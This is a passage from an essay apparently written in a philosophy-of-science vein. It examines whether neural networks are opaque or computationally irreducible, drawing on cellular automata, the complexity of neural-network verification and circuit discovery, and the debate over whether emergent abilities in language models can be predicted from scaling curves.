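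Their third feature is dependence on the training data. Some dependence is the purpose of training, but the order of the data also matters. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it had first been trained on simpler ones, such as squares and circles.

In Stein and Raidl's most striking case, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang changed one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. The classifier trained with it gave a different answer for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude, correctly, that researchers cannot always recognise important features of the data by looking at them. But Koh and Liang found the change by calculating its likely effect, so they anticipated the effect of a change that people could not see.

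### A complete description without understanding

In the natural sciences, sensitivity is a problem because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. If a weather forecast fails, scientists may have used the wrong equations or measured the wind slightly wrong, and it can be hard to tell which. Stein and Raidl point out that this problem does not arise in training. The starting weights are in a file, and the learning algorithm is an exact description of how they change, so researchers do not need to build a model of the process.

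Stein and Raidl think researchers lack *pragmatic understanding*. Scientists have this when they can recognise the characteristic consequences of a description without calculating them exactly, and can use this knowledge to control what happens. Feedback also makes it hard to find a useful theory of how the weights move, so researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics. Stein and Raidl list the usual weaknesses of such work, including experiments that favour the result the researchers hope for and poorly defined concepts.

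They conclude that learning opacity is due neither to a lack of access nor to human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible. They suspect that looking for ways to reduce it "might be a pipe dream" unless people build interpretable systems from the outset.

Stein and Raidl's point about access is convincing, but their point about cognitive limits does not fit their own definition. Whether someone can foresee a consequence without exact calculation depends partly on how good that person is at foreseeing things. An agent who could do in its head what a computer does in a month might not find training opaque. The complexity of the weights' movements also does not show that every useful question about them is hard. The calculation with $ns^2/2$ ignores the individual weights and still predicts whether a network can start to learn. Stein and Raidl suggest that coarse-graining might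 be a promising approach.

### Whether emergence and opacity imply each other

Emergence does not imply opacity. The XOR network is emergent under the more permissive definitions but transparent under every definition in this section. A person can know its nine parameters, check every row of the truth table, state the rule the network follows, and work out what changing a bias would do.

Weak emergence in Bedau's sense is more closely related to opacity, and Humphreys connects the two. He describes simulations of many interacting agents, in which large-scale patterns appear that people could not have found without running the simulation and whose details they cannot grasp. But a simulation can be unavoidable and still be short. Applying the rule five times may be the quickest way to find the R pentomino's shape after five steps, and a person can do that on squared paper. Weak emergence makes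 a process opaque only when there are too many steps for a person to follow.

Opacity does not imply emergence either. A table that pairs each of ten million numbers with a random digit is opaque by the standards of Humphreys and of Durán and Formanek, because nobody could memorise it or check it by hand. Yet the table has no qualities that its rows lack, apart from trivial ones such as its length. By Beisbart's standard, however, the table is transparent. It gives 7 for a certain number because that number's row contains a 7, and anyone can say what it would give if the row contained an 8.

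A network with eight billion random weights is a better counterexample, because it is also opaque by Beisbart's standard but has no emergent abilities. If it has the same design as the Llama model, both networks perform the same number of operations. Their size therefore makes them impossible to check by hand, with or without training. Training gave the Llama model the abilities that people want explained.

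### Opacity as a normal feature of complex systems

Some philosophers think people should expect opacity and worry about it less. *Epistemic opacity* (Schoeman, 2025) proposes treating artificial networks as models of the brain again, not merely as engineering tools. On this view, opacity may be "an emergent feature of a complex system" rather than a problem, since people struggle to understand large networks much as they struggle to understand brains.

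Opacity is an odd candidate for an emergent feature, because in Humphreys's sense it depends not only on the system but also on who is trying to understand it and when. The comparison with brains also obscures how much more of a network researchers can examine. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody can replay her career to find out. With a network, researchers could print out every calculation and, if they had kept the records, repeat the training. Søgaard concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people.

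Humphreys and Creel also disagree about what to do if opacity can't be removed. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that in such cases "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve models by trial and error. Creel considers this premature. Scientists need some transparency to detect errors and give explanations, and doctors often refuse to use diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even when the systems reduce mistakes.

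Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that may classify medical images as showing cancer because of non-medical information accidentally left in them. In his later work, Humphreys feared that scientists would lose control of research that depends on representations they cannot interpret. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of the process.

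Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that an opaque method can be reliable if scientists can check its results independently. Astronomers who photograph black holes collect data faster than they can analyse it, and a network could help them even if nobody understood how it worked, provided that other methods confirmed its images. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because the limited understanding of these simulations also restricts how far astronomers can trust networks that rely on them. People can easily check a photograph classifier by looking at the photographs themselves, but independent checks are much harder to arrange for a language model's behaviour on all the texts that nobody has written yet.

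## Whether the outcome can be known only by running the network

People may find a network opaque only because they lack time or insight. A stronger claim is that some processes have no shortcut, so even an unlimited intellect could learn the outcome only by working through the steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes *computationally irreducible* in the 1980s, and several philosophers have since used the idea to argue that no possible observer could predict emergent qualities. If their argument holds for networks, the only way to find out what a model will do is to run it.

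### Rule 110 and the argument from irreducibility

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata even simpler than the Game of Life. They consist of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule that produces the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. This is Rule 110:

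| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row of the table, read as a binary number, is 110. A cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, except when it and both its neighbours are black. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern grows to the left, and its first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Later rows mix regular and irregular patterns, and nobody has found a formula for them. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes black if it or either neighbour is black. A single black cell becomes $2n + 1$ black cells after $n$ steps, so anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the earlier rows.

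The argument from such automata to emergence has four premises:

1. A process is irreducible if the quickest way to find its outcome takes as many steps as the process itself.
2. Rule 110 and many other processes, in computers and in nature, are irreducible.
3. No observer can predict the outcome of an irreducible process except by simulating it.
4. A quality is emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it.

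The outcomes of these processes would then be emergent for everyone and would stay so, whatever scientists discover. The fourth premise comes from Bedau's definition. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, likewise defines emergence in terms of simulations that cannot be compressed, because definitions based on parts and wholes count too many ordinary properties as emergent.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, explains why the second premise matters so much to Bedau. We have a formula for the position of a pendulum at any time, but not for the position of the ball in a pinball machine. Before trigonometry, nobody had a formula for the pendulum either, so someone may yet find one for pinball unless irreducibility guarantees that none exists.

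The evidence for the second premise is incomplete. Wolfram bases it on a conjecture that any process that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern is *universal*, meaning that with the right starting state it could carry out any computation a computer can. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but researchers have proved the same for only a few other automata, and extending the conjecture to natural processes is even more speculative.

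Complicated behaviour is not enough to establish irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives Rule 90 as an example of a class of automata with random-looking patterns. Wolfram claims there are no short cuts for this class. Under Rule 90, a cell's new colour is the XOR of its two neighbours. After two steps, its colour is the XOR of the cells two places away on either side, because the cell's own starting colour enters twice and cancels out. The two-step rule has the same form as the original, so the argument repeats for 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. After 1,024 steps, each cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 1,024 places away, a short cut that someone who saw only the patterns might never suspect.

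In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) defines a function $f$ as irreducible if every machine that computes $f(n)$ has to pass through close approximations of $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on, where "close" means that a very short calculation turns the approximation into the true value. Zwirn acknowledges that nobody has proved that Rule 110, or any function, meets this definition. A related idea in computer science is that some problems are "inherently sequential", meaning that sharing the work among many processors can't speed it up dramatically. According to *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023), most computer scientists believe such problems exist, but this is also unproved.

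### Tabatabaei Ghomi's reply

Tabatabaei Ghomi grants that irreducible processes exist but disputes the third premise. Wolfram never says exactly what "as many steps" means, and Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that no precise definition of it implies unpredictability in the ordinary sense.

Wolfram's writings best fit an interpretation based on the halting problem. Turing proved that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Questions about the long-term behavior of a universal automaton have the same difficulty. But the proof still allows many algorithms that each cover a broad range of cases. For example, Rule 110 is easy to predict when the starting row is entirely white, because the row stays white forever.

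Other authors interpret irreducibility in terms of how fast the work grows. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a population of bacteria that starts with one, in which every bacterium divides in two in each generation and none dies. There are at least three ways to calculate its size:

| Method | Operations for $n$ generations | Operations for 32 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Add one for every bacterium already present | $2^n - 1$ | 4,294,967,295 |
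| Double the total once per generation | $n$ | 32 |
| Calculate $2^n$ by repeated squaring | about $\log_2 n$ | 5 |

Only the last method skips the generations in between. Rudy Rucker took irreducibility to mean that no such formula exists. But even without the formula, doubling would give the answer long before adding did, so the outcome of adding would still be predictable.

Zwirn's definition implies that no method has a better rate of growth, but a method with a better rate of growth is certain to be faster only for large $n$. Suppose a clumsy version of the doubling method takes 100 operations per generation. Ordinary doubling has the same rate of growth but is 100 times faster. Even adding, which has a far worse rate of growth, needs only 511 operations for nine generations, while the clumsy method needs 900. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility in this sense guarantees unpredictability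 only as time approaches infinity. Bedau has a fair answer to this part, because a method that runs through the same generations more quickly is still a simulation, and the third premise allows for prediction by simulation.

Another interpretation equates irreducibility with NP-hardness. Nobody has a method for solving any NP-hard problem exactly in a time that grows only as a power of the input's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is finding the shortest round trip through 100 towns, which would supposedly take $10^{62}$ centuries even for a demon that used every atom in the universe as a processor. Good approximate solutions are often easy to find, however, and researchers have shown that even an amoeba can find some.

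The figure of $10^{62}$ centuries is misleading, because it seems to be based on the demon trying every route. People using better methods have found the exact shortest route through particular sets of tens of thousands of towns. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it rules out even less than Tabatabaei Ghomi supposes.

Another way round irreducibility is to accept a less precise description. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld coarse-grained cellular automata by treating each block of neighbouring cells as a single cell. They found that patterns produced by a supposedly irreducible rule, such as Rule 110, can become patterns of a much simpler rule, such as Rule 0. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes more generally, from cases like the gas laws, that irreducibility merely reflects people's failure to find the relevant variables.

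The Rule 0 example does not justify so much optimism. Under this rule, every cell turns white at the first step and stays white, so the coarse description is perfectly predictable but no longer distinguishes one run from another. A coarse-graining is useful only if it preserves the information someone wants. The gas laws do this for pressure, but other systems may not have variables that do it for every question.

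### Prediction comes in degrees

Tabatabaei Ghomi's main point is that scientists never demand perfect predictions. Weather forecasters, for example, often measure success by the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_{ij} - E_{ij})^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on day $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. With two outcomes, rain and no rain, the best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Imagine two forecasters who both favour rain on six of ten days, all of which turn out to be rainy. The one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.66, which is worse. Other scores could reward precision or forecasts that reach further ahead, but all of them would still put predictions on a scale.

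This creates a dilemma for Bedau and Huneman. If a phenomenon is emergent whenever nobody can predict it *perfectly* without simulating it, then every natural phenomenon is emergent, since all measurements contain some error. If it is emergent only when nobody can predict it *well*, irreducibility does not show that anything is emergent. Huneman also requires the system to show stable regularities on a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility on the small scale then makes no observable difference.

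Treating emergence as a matter of degree does not help much either. Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by how much computation it takes to derive a phenomenon, but acknowledged that the amount depends on the formal language and on how the steps are counted.

Nobody appears to have published a direct answer to Tabatabaei Ghomi. Zwirn's later defence of emergence does not mention the critique, but Zwirn accepts a related point, that beings who could run thousands of steps in their heads would not be surprised by the Game of Life. On this view, surprise depends on the observer, and only the lack of a short cut is objective.

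By contrast, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025) argue in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem* that strong emergence is plausible. They assume that the universe works like a computer with a finite number of steps, so some halting problems are too large to solve anywhere within it. A proof from 2021 implies that someone could still verify a solution, under certain assumptions about quantum mechanics. If a robot moved only after verifying such a solution, its movement would depend on information that the universe could not have derived, which they think would indicate strong emergence. But the robot's movement would follow from the message it received and the check it carried out, so nothing further seems needed to explain it.

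The dilemma is weaker for networks than for natural systems. Tabatabaei Ghomi's claim that everything would count as emergent relies on measurement error, and a file of weights contains none. Perfect prediction is easy for the XOR network or Rule 254. For digital systems, the strict standard therefore separates cases that have a shortcut from cases that do not. Someone who cannot meet that standard may still know something useful.

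### One forward pass

The halting problem does not arise for a single forward pass, which always ends because the number of layers is fixed. A pass is also quick, so developers can run a copy of a model on a given input long before any user does. They can therefore predict the network's answer exactly, even if it can be derived only by simulation.

Havlík argues that nobody can determine in advance whether a model will recognise the next picture as a cat, because the model lacks the algorithmic rules that make the steps of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) predictable. This contrast is mistaken because a forward pass is an algorithm, and it determines the label of any picture that someone already has. Turing also proved that no general method exists for predicting what Turing machines will do.

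Whether a forward pass has a short cut is a separate question, and small networks show that either answer is possible. Three step units are enough to work out the new colour of a cell under Rule 110. Call the left neighbour $l$, the cell $c$ and the right neighbour $r$:

$$h_1 = \text{step}(c + r - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \text{step}(l + c + r - 2.5)$$
$$y = \text{step}(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5)$$

The first unit outputs 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is black, the second outputs 1 only if the cell and both its neighbours are black, and the output unit is the same as in the XOR network. A row of these networks computes one step of Rule 110, so stacking 1,024 rows makes a 2,048-layer network that computes 1,024 steps. If there is no shortcut for working out the result of Rule 110, there is none for working out the output of this network.

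The same construction with the original XOR network computes Rule 90. This network also has 2,048 layers, but two would be enough, because every output is the XOR of two distant inputs. The two deep networks have the same kind of units and very similar weights. Depth and nonlinearity therefore do not determine whether a network is irreducible, and nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible.

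Approximate shortcuts exist for language models. In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This saves time only because the small model is often right.

### All inputs at once

Establishing that a network *never* does something is much harder. A ReLU unit is either off, when it outputs 0, or on, when it passes on its sum unchanged. If the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single linear function. An efficient method called linear programming can then check whether any input produces those states and leads to the behavior in question. But each additional unit doubles the number of possible combinations of states, from 1,024 for ten units to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300.

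A clever method can skip many combinations, but probably not enough of them in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, by translating logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, one has to set variables to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every clause in a list holds. A clause has three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". One unit can check this clause:

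$$\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

The unit outputs 1 when $x_2$ is 1 and the others are 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it is 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to detect them. For each variable it adds up

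$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

which is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle fast, and most computer scientists think that is impossible. Finding a violation is no harder than the puzzles, however, because someone who is told which units are on can confirm one with a single linear program. Problems that are NP-hard but this easy to confirm are called NP-complete.

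These networks have only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's organisers use 100 such networks, with known answers, to check verification tools for bugs.

The competition gives some idea of how much the worst case matters in practice. The best tools first work out the range of values each unit's sum can take. If two inputs both lie between 0.9 and 1, for example, $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so that unit is always on and the tool can ignore the case where it is off. The tools consider both cases only when a unit could be either on or off. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, proving that the required property held in 1,982 of them and finding a violation in the other 1,182.

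The questions were harder for six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. For each of 60,000 pairs of a classifier and a photograph, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether any tiny change to the pixels could produce a wrong label. It ran out of time in 2,994 cases, about 5 per cent overall but 14 per cent for one wide network. That network classified 85 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but the tool could certify its answer for only 60 per cent of them.

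These results support Tabatabaei Ghomi's view that NP-hardness leaves most practical cases open. But each question covers only images very similar to one photograph, and a guarantee for all photographs of cats would require a mathematical definition of that set. The competition's transformers are also very small, with two or three layers.

Nobody can yet verify a whole language model in this way. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead examined language models one layer at a time to find out how far a sparse autoencoder could depart from the activity it is meant to describe when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, they could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features would stay among the top 20. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed the model's own prediction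 of the next token in 21 per cent of cases.

The problem is even harder without access to the weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tester who sees only a model's replies may have to try every possible text. It recommends restricting verification to sets of texts that can be described compactly, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

Tabatabaei Ghomi writes that irreducibility shows only that "we cannot ask for the moon", and that nobody needs it anyway. Safety questions sometimes do require something close to it. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions for one prompt in a million. A test of 10,000 random prompts would give an excellent estimate of the model's usual behaviour, which is useful for many purposes, but would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a case. If a million users each sent one prompt, the failure would still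 occur about once.

### Finding the circuit

If researchers can't check every input, they might look for the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, called a circuit, and reason about that instead. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output by itself, either for specified inputs (a *local* circuit) or for all possible inputs (a *global* circuit).

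Finding a local sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, and it remains hard even for shallow networks. Many global versions are harder still. A forward pass is enough to check a proposed local circuit, but checking a global one requires showing that no input produces a discrepancy, a problem like the one Katz and colleagues studied.

Their results also limit one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's replies. Approximate solutions are easy to find for some NP-hard problems, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit problems remain intractable even if one accepts a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or a method that usually but not always succeeds. These results concern the worst case, so a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the practical failures of existing methods suggest otherwise.

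They also identified more modest goals that are achievable. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. The whole network is trivially sufficient for its own behaviour, so researchers can start there and remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour fails. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal. For a single input, this search takes at most one forward pass per neuron. The circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, so it is a poor explanation, but researchers can use it to find where to intervene to stop the behaviour.

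The difference between local and global circuits also helps explain why a circuit can match the model on every input researchers tried and still fail on others.

### Text that a model reads back

A language model has a fixed number of layers, but the number of forward passes it runs depends on how much it writes, because each token requires a new pass. Models that reason step by step may write thousands of tokens before they reply.

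Rule 110 illustrates what a model gains from this. A transformer with suitable weights could write out the rows one cell at a time, for as many rows as it had room. For each new cell, attention would fetch the three relevant cells from the previous row, and the three-unit network above would compute the colour. In a single pass, the transformer can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, set by its number of layers, however long the input is. So if Rule 110 is inherently sequential, a transformer of fixed depth would need the intermediate text, because it could not give the $n$th row in one pass for every $n$.

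The halting problem now applies too, at least in theory. Rule 110 is universal, so a model with unlimited room for text could carry out any computation, and no algorithm could tell for every prompt whether the model would ever write a particular word. Real models can read back only a limited amount of text, and developers limit the length of the models' answers. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, anyone can find out by running the model for at most 100,000 passes. This still takes little compute for one prompt, but a lot for a large set of tests. Verification also becomes harder, because a guarantee about the final answer has to cover thousands of passes.

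Outcomes often remain easy to predict in Tabatabaei Ghomi's looser sense. If someone asks a capable model to multiply 17 by 24 and show its working, the exact wording is hard to predict, but the answer will almost certainly be 408. People reading the working as it appears may also guess the conclusion well before the end. An agent that browses the web is less predictable, because its behaviour depends on pages that its developers have not seen and that may not exist yet.

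### Randomness in the output

The random choice of tokens that makes chatbots vary their answers has nothing to do with irreducibility. The network gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software chooses the first token 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0 it almost always chooses the first. Havlík also mentions two other common settings. *Top-k* allows only the $k$ most likely tokens, and *top-p* allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

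Someone who knows the two scores understands this example completely but still can't predict the next token, because it is drawn at random. Rule 110 has no randomness, but nobody knows a short cut for working out its result. Developers can remove the randomness from a model by always choosing the most likely token, or make it repeatable by recording the seed for the random draws. Neither makes it easier to predict how the model will behave over all inputs.

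Some variation can remain even then, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The hardware divides long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can change between runs. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

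Rounding also affects formal verification. In the 2026 competition, a verification tool and the organisers' reference software could give different answers about whether an input violated a property if the output was very close to the boundary. The organisers settled on one version of the reference software and put violations that held only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no verdict on such borderline cases holds for every implementation of the same network.

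## Whether sudden new abilities can be forecast

Developers about to spend months and large sums on a new model would like to know what it will be able to do, but they cannot test it before training. They can predict its average loss quite accurately. Individual abilities are harder to predict because some were absent from smaller models and then appeared over a narrow range of sizes.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

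For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An average loss of 2.2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.2}$, or 11 per cent. When developers train models of increasing size on the same amount of text, the average loss follows a *scaling law*:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

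Here $N$ is the number of parameters (weights and biases), and $L_\infty$ is a floor on the loss that increasing size alone cannot lower. Developers estimate $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ from small models. Suppose the floor is 1.8, $N_0$ is one billion and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters then have losses of 2.8, 2.3 and 2.05. Each fourfold increase halves the distance to the floor, so a model with 64 billion should reach about 1.93. Real exponents are smaller, so real models improve more slowly, but their curves are just as regular.

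Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrast this regularity with sudden improvements on particular tasks. Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

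A smooth fall in the average loss can also hide sudden gains in individual skills. Suppose a model can learn 1,000 separate skills, and each lowers the loss by 0.001 when the model acquires it. If the gains are spread out over training, the loss seems to fall smoothly by a total of 1, although the model acquired each skill suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that language models learn this way. If they are right, a perfect forecast of the loss would show how many skills a model will have gained but not which ones.

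*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists about twenty abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. The size at which an ability appeared differed between model families. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model. Size was therefore a poor predictor of even a known ability. Better training data could also lower the size required. LLaMA-13B, a later model trained on more text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

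"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a case in which a model's developers misjudged why it failed. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. They did not foresee that scaling up would be enough without such a change, as Google's PaLM later showed by beating chance with 540 billion parameters.

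### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

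| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that is right 0.1 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and scoring zero.

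The GPT-3 figures look less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for whole answers correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent for single digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, which measure whether the output matches the target exactly and whether the option the model rates most probable is correct. This percentage is weaker evidence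 than it seems, because researchers use one of these two metrics for a large share of the tests. A comparison on LaMDA is more convincing. The model's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers with the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities the model assigns.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, although according to a footnote they are not. If a model either knows how to do a whole problem or gets every token wrong, a 0.9 chance per token means a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer, not the 35 per cent that the formula gives. A sudden rise in the score would then mean that the model's ability had also risen suddenly.

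Strict scores are still useful to people who need a fully correct answer, such as an accountant adding up a sum. But the objection suggests that researchers might forecast these scores by measuring the chance of getting each token right in small models, extrapolating it to a larger model, and calculating the strict score from the result. The tests on GPT-3 and LaMDA support the first step, but they used existing models, so they don't show that anyone can extrapolate to a model not yet trained. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

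### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted the scores against the loss each model had reached in training, rather than against its size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a large one that had reached it sooner.

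On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in both English and Chinese. The shared threshold is a little less striking because the four tests are of only two kinds, examinations and word problems.

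For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This is a continuous quantity, and it too stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain why this need not mean that the model was learning the subject. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

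On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random option gets a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Spreading its probability evenly across the options would halve that to 0.75 without making it any better at picking the right answer. A smooth Brier curve is therefore good evidence against a jump in ability only where the score is already below 0.75.

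The result for the two examinations is a counterexample to the view that scoring explains every jump. For the word problems, however, Du and colleagues counted only exact answers, so the objection about ten-token answers still applies.

A loss threshold would make some abilities predictable. In the invented scaling law above, the loss reaches 2.2 at 6.25 billion parameters, where $(1/N)^{0.5}$ equals 0.4 with $N$ in billions. Developers who knew this threshold could predict that a model with 4 billion parameters would still score at chance and that one with 16 billion would score higher. But they would have to learn the threshold from a model that had already crossed it, and they could not reuse it for a model trained on other text, because the loss depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens. The method is therefore useful for predicting when the next model in a series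 will acquire an ability that an earlier one had, but much less useful for abilities that no model has shown.

### Success and failure split by seed

Scaling curves usually come from a single training run at each size, which is not enough for some abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between. By contrast, the small changes that Summers and Dinneen made to a classifier's starting weights hardly affected its overall accuracy.

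Such a split can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose 40 per cent of networks of one size score 95 and the rest score 0, while at the next size 60 per cent score 95. The average rises from 38 to 57, but the most common result rises from 0 to 95. A researcher who trains one network of each size may well see that jump, while another using different seeds may see no change or even a decline. When Zhao and colleagues plotted results for single seeds, some showed a sudden breakthrough and others a nearly straight line, although the data and settings were the same.

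The split remained when they used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so strict scoring did not create it. They also found a more definite threshold. Successful networks first appeared with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer (separate attention calculations that run side by side), well below the size at which most networks succeeded. A curve based on one run per size would have greatly overestimated the size at which success becomes possible.

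A second experiment involved grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives the wrong result here but the right one in simpler sentences. The training questions fitted both rules. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences that distinguish the two, while some learned the other and scored 0. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent because they followed neither rule consistently. The larger networks were better on average, but their individual results were harder to predict.

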